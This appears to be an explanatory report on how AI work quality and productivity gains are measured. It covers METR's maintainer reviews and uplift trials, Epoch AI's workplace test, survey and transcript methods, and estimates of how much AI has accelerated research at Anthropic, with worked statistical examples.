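METR measured how often reviewers turn down human work that had already passed. SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs mentioned above, counts a patch (a proposed code change) as correct if it passes automated tests. In March 2026, METR reported on whether the people who run the projects would accept such patches.

Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 by people. The AI patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The projects had already merged all 47 human patches into their code. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, though they may have recognised some of the human ones. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which the models hadn't been told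 to write.

For the main result, METR counted every AI patch that failed the automated tests as a rejection. It checked this assumption on a small sample covering 27 repairs and found only one where a valid patch had failed the tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the real projects had already accepted all of them. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. They may have rejected some patches because reviewers differ over style or because standards have changed since the original decision.

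METR therefore treats 68% as the highest score one could expect and divides the AI's acceptance rate by it:

corrected score = AI acceptance rate ÷ human acceptance rate.

The corrected score is a model's acceptance rate divided by the 68% acceptance rate for human patches, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 50%. The automated scores need no correction because every human patch passes the tests. After the correction, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 points below their automated scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points before it. METR estimates that, even after the correction, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

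The division is exactly right if reviewers make only one kind of mistake, rejecting good patches, and make it equally often for people and AI. If they also accept some bad patches, the corrected score is too high. Suppose maintainers accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, and a share *g* of the AI's patches are good. An acceptance rate of 34% then means

0.68*g* + 0.10(1 − *g*) = 0.34,

so *g* is about 41%, not 50%. The correction could also err in the other direction, for example if maintainers recognised old human patches and went easy on them.

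The 68% comes from a sample of 47 human patches, so it is also uncertain by about 13 points either way. That alone would put the corrected score in the example anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. But acceptance was well below the automated score in all three projects, by 18, 23 and 43 points, so one strict reviewer is unlikely to explain the gap.

METR warns that the result doesn't compare people and AI under equal conditions. Human developers usually revise a patch after feedback, and the study used their final versions, but each model had only one attempt. If a model's corrected score were 50% and one round of comments fixed half of its rejected patches, the score would rise to 75%. METR thinks better instructions could also solve many of the problems, especially those of code quality, and doesn't claim that the models are unable to pass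 review.

In an earlier study, from August 2025, METR staff reviewed 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the staff estimated that fixing each of those would take a person 26 minutes on average. The original work had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. A rejected patch can therefore still save most of the work, which an acceptance rate alone doesn't show.

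The choice of judge also changes other measures that rely on automated scoring. METR's estimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon from the same data fell from about 50 minutes when based on automated tests to about 8 minutes when based on maintainers' decisions. The evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates also improved more slowly than automated scores is weak, because the difference largely disappears when METR leaves out GPT-5, the only model in the study that wasn't the best on the benchmark at its release.

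### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

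Epoch AI graded the models' work with a rubric of requirements that it would also apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong reported on six models, including newer versions of both, and again none met the employee standard.

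A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it misses may be the hardest ones. According to Hong and colleagues, models in the October round did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, a mistake that would have remained in the published work if someone had fixed the formatting and trusted the conclusion.

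Two features of the test make the models look worse than a direct comparison with employees would. First, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If an evaluator drops the tasks that AI can do, the AI will fail most of what remains. Second, the employee standard is a rule about what Epoch AI will publish, not a measurement of what its employees produce in one attempt. Good human work can fail review too, as METR's maintainers showed. To find out whether the models are worse than the staff, Epoch AI would need to grade employees' first drafts blind with the same rubric.

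Newsroom America describes two judgement-heavy tasks from METR's November update that use different standards. METR's researchers applied an employer's standard to AI-designed evaluations, as people who would use them, and found none useful. The other task compared models with people at scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did worse.

The failure to design a useful evaluation is hard to interpret without knowing how often people succeed at the same task. Experienced researchers also discard most of their ideas. If METR's staff found only one in 20 of their colleagues' proposals useful, a model with the same success rate would have a 36% chance of producing no useful proposals in 20 attempts. The result does show that METR can't yet hand this task to a model. The philosophy result is better evidence of a gap between people and AI because people did the same task, though philosophy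 has no undisputed answer key, so any score depends on whose judgments count as correct.

### Typical work, the best work or good enough work

These studies compare AI's work with three kinds of standard. The first is a typical professional's work, which GDPval approximates using work by experts who are somewhat better than typical. The second is the work of the best available expert. The third is the employer's or client's own standard, which may be higher or lower than what a typical professional delivers.

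The choice can matter more than the choice of model. In an invented example, reviewers rate deliverables from 0 to 100. An AI and a typical professional both average 60, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the best expert averages 80, with a standard deviation of 10. If all the scores follow bell curves, the AI passes as often as this:

| Standard | AI's pass rate |
|---|---|
| At least as good as the typical professional's deliverable | 50% |
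| At least as good as the best expert's deliverable | 13% |
| An employer's bar of 50 | 75% |
| An employer's bar of 70 | 25% |

The professional would have the same pass rates, since their work is just as good. A headline that AI "fails 75% of real tasks" would be accurate under the strict employer's standard, but the professional would also fail 75% of them. A low pass rate shows that AI is worse than people only if people have taken the same test.

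The typical professional is the right standard for claims about parity, and for an employer who would otherwise hire one. Matching the best expert matters where a small difference in quality is worth a lot, as in surgery or a major lawsuit, but few employers need it for routine work. An employer's own standard for accepting work is the most relevant to a decision about automation, though it applies only to that employer and can change. For instance, software maintainers may relax their rules about readable code if AI does most of the reading.

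### Automating a task, a job or an occupation

Even for a single task, the standard affects how much an employer gains. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed if an expert tries the AI once, reviews the result and redoes the task whenever the AI's version is not the better one:

expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time.

For GPT-5, the expected time is about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, compared with 404 for an expert working alone. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert at producing a deliverable, but the whole process is only 1.12 times faster. If a model's win rate were below about 28%, using it would take longer than having the expert work alone.

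This estimate assumes that the expert redoes everything that isn't better than their own work. If they redid only the 18% of deliverables that were unfit for use, the expected time would fall to about 186 minutes. An employer who accepts any usable work would therefore save more than half of the expert's time, compared with about a tenth under the stricter standard. Both figures are projections, not measurements of people at work, and they don't account for serious mistakes that the expert misses in review.

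A job is harder to automate than the tasks in it. Workers also decide what needs doing, get missing information from colleagues and deal with clients who change their minds. GDPval leaves out work that requires communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve teamwork or interaction with the client. A Remote Labor Index project is closer to a job than a GDPval task is, because it covers everything a client paid a freelancer to deliver. If an AI completes one, the client could have done without the freelancer for that project. Epoch AI's test is the strongest evidence about jobs at a particular workplace, but AI failures on it are weak evidence about employers with simpler work or lower standards.

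Claims about an occupation also require a representative sample of its tasks, weighted by how much time people spend on them. GDPval comes closest, since it started from government data on what each occupation does. But the published set has only five tasks per occupation and covers 14% of the government-listed tasks. If an AI did three of an occupation's five tasks well, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate across similar tasks would run from about 15% to 95%. GDPval also counts an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its work is, so even a perfect score could leave up to 40% of the work untested.

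In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing occupations by their share of GDP. They expect the best models to have most of their effect in a few fields, and their rival benchmark covers areas such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity but leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the most capable models, because many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of using them. But it works poorly for estimating how much of the economy AI could automate, since a high score in chip design is no evidence that AI could do the jobs of the far larger number of people who work in offices, shops and local government.

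## Measuring how much AI speeds up skilled workers

Researchers can measure how much time AI saves directly, by timing skilled people on real work with AI on some tasks and without it on others. The GDPval calculation projects the savings instead.

Studies report results as either a percentage change in time or a speed-up factor, and the two are easy to confuse. If a 10-hour task takes 8 hours with AI, the change in time is −20%. The speed-up factor is the old time divided by the new one, or 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. The difference between the two measures widens as gains grow, so a −50% change in time is a factor of 2, and −80% is a factor of 5.

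### The early-2025 trial

The best-known measurement is now mostly of historical interest because the AI it tested is so old. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial for METR between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average.

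Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tools or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it wasn't, they could still use search engines but no generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models.

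The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

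Some earlier studies measured output by lines of code or the number of changes submitted, but AI can raise both without helping developers get more done. Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before randomly deciding which ones allowed AI, so the work was the same either way. In their trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain even though the tools slowed them down.

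The 19% slowdown depends on a statistical correction. The raw average times differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder, based on the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers adjusted for this. Other estimation methods gave similar results. The 19% is also the effect of allowing developers to use AI, and in the recordings that the researchers checked, developers didn't use it on about 16% of the tasks where they could have. If having AI available made no difference to those tasks, the slowdown on the tasks where developers did use it was about 23%.

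Screen recordings show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more on writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so presumably used it where it didn't help.
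- They already knew the code very well.
- The projects were large and complex, with over a million lines of code on average.
- The AI was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

They found evidence against six others, including outdated models and cheating, and couldn't settle the remaining ten.

Most of the five factors would matter less in other settings. METR's project maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors on the same work, so a developer with five years on a project is about the hardest human baseline for an AI tool to improve on. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code.

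Sixteen people is also a small sample. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, assumes that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeat trials with the same AI could plausibly find anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more. The reanalysis puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. This is a much weaker conclusion than the published interval suggests, but it depends heavily on the assumed variation between trials.

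The finding about developers' beliefs has held up better. Developers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated its benefit by a factor of about 1.5. They had done the work themselves, and their forecasts predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer. But they misjudged the difference AI made, probably because nobody sees the same task done both ways.

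### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first study. Developers earned $50 an hour.

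| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but METR (2026) considers the numbers an unreliable signal mainly because the developers had become unwilling to work without AI. More of them declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for fear that the coin flip would forbid AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

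An invented example shows how much damage this can do. A developer has 100 tasks that each take one hour without AI. AI would cut 30 of them to 20 minutes and makes no difference to the other 70. If the developer submits everything, the work takes

70 × 1 hour + 30 × ⅓ hour = 80 hours

with AI, compared with 100 hours without it, a saving of 20%. But if the developer withholds the 30 tasks on which AI helps, the trial contains only the 70 on which it doesn't. Those take an hour each under both conditions, and the trial finds no saving at all.

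Randomisation can't fix this, because it makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable with each other but doesn't affect which tasks developers submit. Adding more tasks would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. The estimate can even have the wrong sign. If AI made each of the 70 ordinary tasks 10% slower, the trial would show a 10% slowdown, even though AI would still save the developer 13% of their time overall.

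Losing people has the same effect as losing tasks, because the people who refuse to work without AI probably gain the most from it. METR thinks they refused mainly because they expected more from AI, but the pay cut probably contributed. At $150 an hour, more people would accept doing half of their tasks without AI.

METR also found problems it considers less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the recorded times without AI are too short, which makes AI look less useful. Developers who ran AI agents also found it hard to say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. Someone who runs two tasks side by side for an hour and logs an hour for each makes AI look half as fast as it was. The quality of the finished work also sometimes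 differed between the two conditions, which a comparison of hours doesn't measure.

Most of these errors make AI look less helpful, so METR treats the measured savings as probable lower bounds. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The evidence that the speedup increased is stronger. Tasks went from taking 1.19 times as long with AI as without it to 0.82 times, a drop of 31%, with an interval of about 5% to 50% if the two estimates are treated as independent. The ten developers who returned may not be typical of the original sixteen, but the missing tasks would tend to hide an improvement.

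People have both overstated and understated what the follow-up found. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, responds to posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", but the estimate had changed sign.

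### What could replace the trial

METR lists six ways to continue. Three of them keep randomisation, and each gives up something else.

Shorter and better-paid experiments would make it easier to persuade people to work without AI. But raising pay from $50 to $150 an hour would increase the cost of 800 two-hour tasks from $80,000 to $240,000. A few intense days also can't capture effects that build up over months, such as AI-written code becoming hard to maintain.

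Randomising developers rather than tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing, removes the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But METR expects even more people to refuse to take part if they might lose AI altogether. The design is also less precise because it compares different people. Suppose 28 developers work with AI and 29 without, and that developers' typical times vary by a factor of about 1.65 in either direction. A measured time saving of 20% could then reflect a true effect anywhere from a 38% saving to a slight slowdown.

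Giving everyone the same task takes the choice away from developers, but the result then depends on which task the researchers picked. Becker and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment in which AI made people 56% faster at writing a basic web server, because this is unlike most programming and the AI had probably seen many examples in training. A fixed task is also new to everyone who attempts it, so the design can't measure how AI affects people working on code they know well, like the developers in the first trial.

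METR doesn't list weighted randomization, but it would be an easy change to the original design. If AI were forbidden on 10% of tasks instead of 50%, developers would have much less reason to withhold tasks, but the trial would need about 2.8 times as many tasks for the same margin of error.

The other three options have no comparison group. Evaluations of AI agents working alone measure what AI can do, but not how long people spend instructing and correcting it. Questionnaires are vulnerable to the misjudgment found in the first trial. Data on everyday use is plentiful but hard to interpret. *Vibe Coding* describes Faros AI figures on 22,000 developers, whose individual output gains persisted while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. The output alone would suggest a large productivity gain, but the increases in review time, bugs and incidents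 make the net effect unclear. Without a control group, it is also hard to know how much of these changes AI caused.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes a compromise: estimate how long a task would take without AI, then time someone doing it with AI. Its example task is writing a simple JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs JavaScript code), which it estimates would take 80 hours without AI. With 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI, testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000. The advantage is that nobody has to work without AI, but the time without AI is only an estimate. METR found that experts' estimates of task length are often wrong by a factor of up to four. Averaging over 50 tasks would remove most of the random error, but if the experts overestimated every task by a factor of two, the estimated speed-up would be twice the true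 one.

### An older model as the control condition

METR's November 2026 pilot avoided the refusals by giving everyone AI, and compared people using Fable 5 with people using the older Opus 4.6. Participants had up to eight hours, counting only active human work, to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing AI model. The Fable 5 users matched the Opus 4.6 users' eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

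The design solves the two worst problems of the earlier trials. Few people will refuse to take part over the chance of being assigned an older model, and nobody can withhold a task, because there is only one. Counting active human time also avoids confusion about how to count the hours when an agent works by itself.

A figure relative to working without AI would need a second comparison:

Fable 5 over no AI = (Fable 5 over Opus 4.6) × (Opus 4.6 over no AI).

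The pilot measured only the first term on the right of the equation. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would be alone, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 makes them 3 times as fast, Fable 5 makes them 5.4 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows them down as much as the early-2025 tools slowed METR's developers, Fable 5 makes them 1.5 times as fast. The pilot is consistent with all three. The equation also holds only if people without AI would eventually get as far as people with it, since otherwise no speed-up factor exists.

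A speed-up measured this way can also look larger than the difference in results. Suppose a script initially takes 100 minutes to run, and people with Opus 4.6 cut that to 50 minutes after 4.4 hours of work and 48 minutes after eight. If people with Fable 5 reach 48 minutes after 4.4 hours, they are 1.8 times as fast, but their script runs only two minutes faster than the other group's at that point. These numbers are made up, and the real gap may have been much wider. Where progress flattens out, a slightly better result takes hours more work, so readers need both the hours and the results.

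If METR repeated the experiment with each new model, it could multiply the gains into an index, much as statisticians link yearly price changes. The errors would accumulate too, so if each comparison had a margin of a factor of 1.3, a chain of four would have a margin of about 1.7. The index would still lack a comparison with unaided work unless METR paid some people enough to do the task without AI, which is easier to arrange for one eight-hour task than for half of someone's job.

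### Asking the workers

Surveys are the cheapest source of speed-up figures. A METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, found a median self-reported change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work due to AI tools, though METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. The survey (METR, 2026) asked separately about speed, defined as the difference in how long tasks take, and value, defined as what workers, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Someone who builds an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains a lot of speed but little value if nobody needed the dashboard.

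The first trial suggests a rough correction. If workers in 2026 overestimated AI's speedup by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in 2025, the range of 1.4 to 2 would fall to about 0.9 to 1.3, with no gain at the lower end. This correction is probably too large, because the 2025 developers were less used to AI agents, and people are less likely to imagine a gain of several times that isn't there than one of 20%. But no trial has measured the current size of the error, so a survey can't show that it has gone away.

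Figures from inside AI companies are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if this figure applied to the whole company, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether in exchange for every technical employee working four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, considers this very unlikely.

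Even a careful person whose coding has become four times as fast may well report "4 times" without averaging in the meetings, so the wording of the question matters a great deal. METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its wording, sample size and coarse questions, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the level of risk. In small surveys, one very high answer can also distort the average. If 15 people report a gain of 1.5 times and one reports 8 times, the mean is 1.9, and a reader who sees only the mean can't tell that nearly everyone said 1.5.

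### Estimating the missing half from transcripts

Records of people's work with AI don't rely on memory, but they still include no unaided work for comparison. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff spent gave a speed-up of about 1.5 to 13 times on those tasks.

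Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) had used a similar method on a much larger scale. It had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take with and without AI. By these estimates, the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude reduces task time by about 80%, which leaves roughly 18 minutes. However, a conversation doesn't record what a person does with the answer afterwards. If they spend another half hour checking and correcting it, the saving drops to 47%.

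Transcripts have the opposite selection effect from METR's second trial, since they contain only the tasks that people chose to give to AI. In the invented example with 100 tasks, a developer would use AI on the 30 tasks where it helps. A study of the transcripts would find a speed-up of 3 times, while the trial, which included only the other 70 tasks, would find none. The true speed-up over all the work is 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 times, so both results would be wrong even if both studies measured every minute correctly.

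People also use AI to do things they would never have done by hand, and an AI judge credits each of these with the full time an engineer would have needed. For both reasons, METR treats transcripts as a way to find an upper limit on the productivity gain. For example, if the transcripts showed a gain of only 1.5 times for a worker, that worker's overall gain would almost certainly be smaller.

### From faster coding to more research

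Suppose a study had measured the speed-up for coding perfectly. A researcher at an AI company also reads, plans experiments, interprets results and talks to colleagues, so their total output rises by less. In a METR note from July 2026, Kwa uses a standard formula from economics to work out how much less:

*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1)).

*U* is the factor by which the researcher's output rises, *β* is the share of time they spent on coding before AI, and *g* is the speed-up for coding. The formula assumes that AI doesn't speed up the rest of the work and that researchers divide their time as productively as possible.

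The remaining symbol, *σ*, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one kind of work can make up for less of the other. When *σ* is zero, coding and other work are like left and right shoes, and extra work of one kind is useless without more of the other. When *σ* is high, a researcher can replace a lot of thinking with a lot of code, for instance by running every variant of an experiment instead of working out which one is promising.

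Take a researcher who spent half of their time on coding and now codes four times as fast. If the two kinds of work can't substitute for each other at all, *σ* = 0 and

*U* = (0.5 × 4⁻¹ + 0.5)⁻¹ = 1 ÷ 0.625 = 1.6.

The same answer follows from a 40-hour week. The 20 hours of coding shrink to 5 and the other 20 hours stay as they were, so the old week's work takes 25 hours, and 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6. If the elasticity is 2 instead,

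*U* = (0.5 × 4 + 0.5)¹ = 2.5.

| Elasticity *σ* | Time now spent on coding | Increase in code | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 80% | 6.4 times | 2.5 times |

(At exactly 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as *σ* approaches 1 it approaches *g*^*β*, here the square root of 4.)

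None of these researchers is four times as productive. If they don't substitute coding for other work, even infinitely fast coding would only double their output, because the other half of the job would take as long as before.

The middle case also helps to explain why studies disagree. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value. A researcher with an elasticity of 1 still codes for 20 hours a week but produces four times as much code. The old week's work would now take 25 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.6 on old tasks. Without AI, the new week's work would have taken 100 hours instead of 40 (80 for coding and 20 for everything else), an uplift of 2.5 on new tasks. The value of the output has doubled. A trial that fixes its tasks in advance, like METR's, is designed to measure uplift on old tasks, while a study of transcripts comes closer to measuring uplift on new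 ones.

Kwa applies the formula in reverse. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers added 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, that increase implies that research output rose to 2.75 times its old level for an elasticity of 0.5, 2.83 times for 1 and 2.91 times for 2. The answers are close because of a mathematical coincidence that occurs when code output grows by a factor near 7.4. The elasticity can't be zero, because code output could then have at most doubled.

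The weak point of this estimate is therefore the lines of code, rather than the elasticity. Anthropic says that 8 times is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In METR's first trial, developers who finished tasks under both conditions wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a value near the middle, 1.83, leaves about 4.4 times as much code. Kwa then estimates that output is 1.8 to 2.1 times as high, using a version of the model in which AI helps less with the most important code. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. For example, METR's staff have used AI to build things nobody would have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

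Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. A figure between 1.5 and 3 seems defensible. Anthropic could narrow that range by recording how its researchers divide their time, because the elasticity largely determines whether they code more or less than before.

AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb that, if computing power stays the same, research speeds up by the factor by which researchers' output grows, raised to the power of 0.55. The 1.6 to 2.5 times higher output in the example would then make progress 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

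### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers can also measure the pace of progress directly, without adding up the work of individuals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

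METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

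Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later acceleration look greater than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

A comparison with the company's own past has no control group, so anything else that changed after October 2025 could also have caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the result. METR guesses, much more tentatively, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025.

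If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's extra help would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7. Kwa's estimate from lines of code is almost the same, 1.77, after applying the rule of thumb for computing power. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because Kwa compares 2026 with a period mostly before coding agents, whereas Anthropic's staff already had AI tools for much of METR's reference period. Like the pilot with two models, the assessment measures a gain over older AI, and the gain over no AI should be larger.

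Short summaries tend to omit qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention that the figure was restricted to well-specified tasks, on which AI has improved fastest.

Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning sign, so whether the figure is above or below 2 has attracted attention. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR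 considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so access to the data might not settle the disagreement. A randomised trial inside the company, even one that only compared the newest model with its predecessor, would give a figure Anthropic could publish without revealing how it trains its models.

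## Comparing AI alone with people who use AI

Anyone who claims that AI makes people unnecessary for a task has to compare the AI alone with people using the same AI. It isn't enough to show that the AI beats people working without it, or that it makes them faster or more accurate. Suppose doctors alone diagnose 60% of cases correctly, an AI alone 80%, and doctors using the AI 88%. The AI is 20 points better than doctors alone, but a hospital that left diagnosis to it would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, compared with 12 if doctors used the AI.

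Researchers also mean two different things when they say that people and AI work well together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call positive uplift "human augmentation" and reserve "human-AI synergy" for pairs that do better than the stronger of the two alone. With *H*, *A* and *F* again standing for the scores of the person, the AI and the pair,

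synergy = *F* − max(*H*, *A*),

where max(*H*, *A*) is the higher of the two solo scores. This is always the smaller of uplift and human contribution. In the hospital example, uplift is 28 points and human contribution is 8, so synergy is 8.

### The 2024 meta-analysis and its update

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, they included 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Most of the AI systems were not generative. The researchers pooled the results using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

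| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The stronger of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The stronger, on decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The stronger, on creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The stronger, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The stronger, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

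If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that the average person with AI outscored about 74% of people without it. But on average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger.

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. The difference between the two task types was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes, so it could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let people supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

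One experiment shows why it matters whether people or the AI are stronger at a task. It tested different tasks with the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and people using the AI 69%. At identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and people using the AI 90%.

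These scores allow a rough estimate of how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, exactly one of them was right on about 48% of the hotel reviews. People must then have picked the right answer in about 60% of those cases, but they would have been right in 69% if they had always sided with the AI. For the bird photographs, the same calculation gives about 86%, compared with 61% if people had always trusted themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

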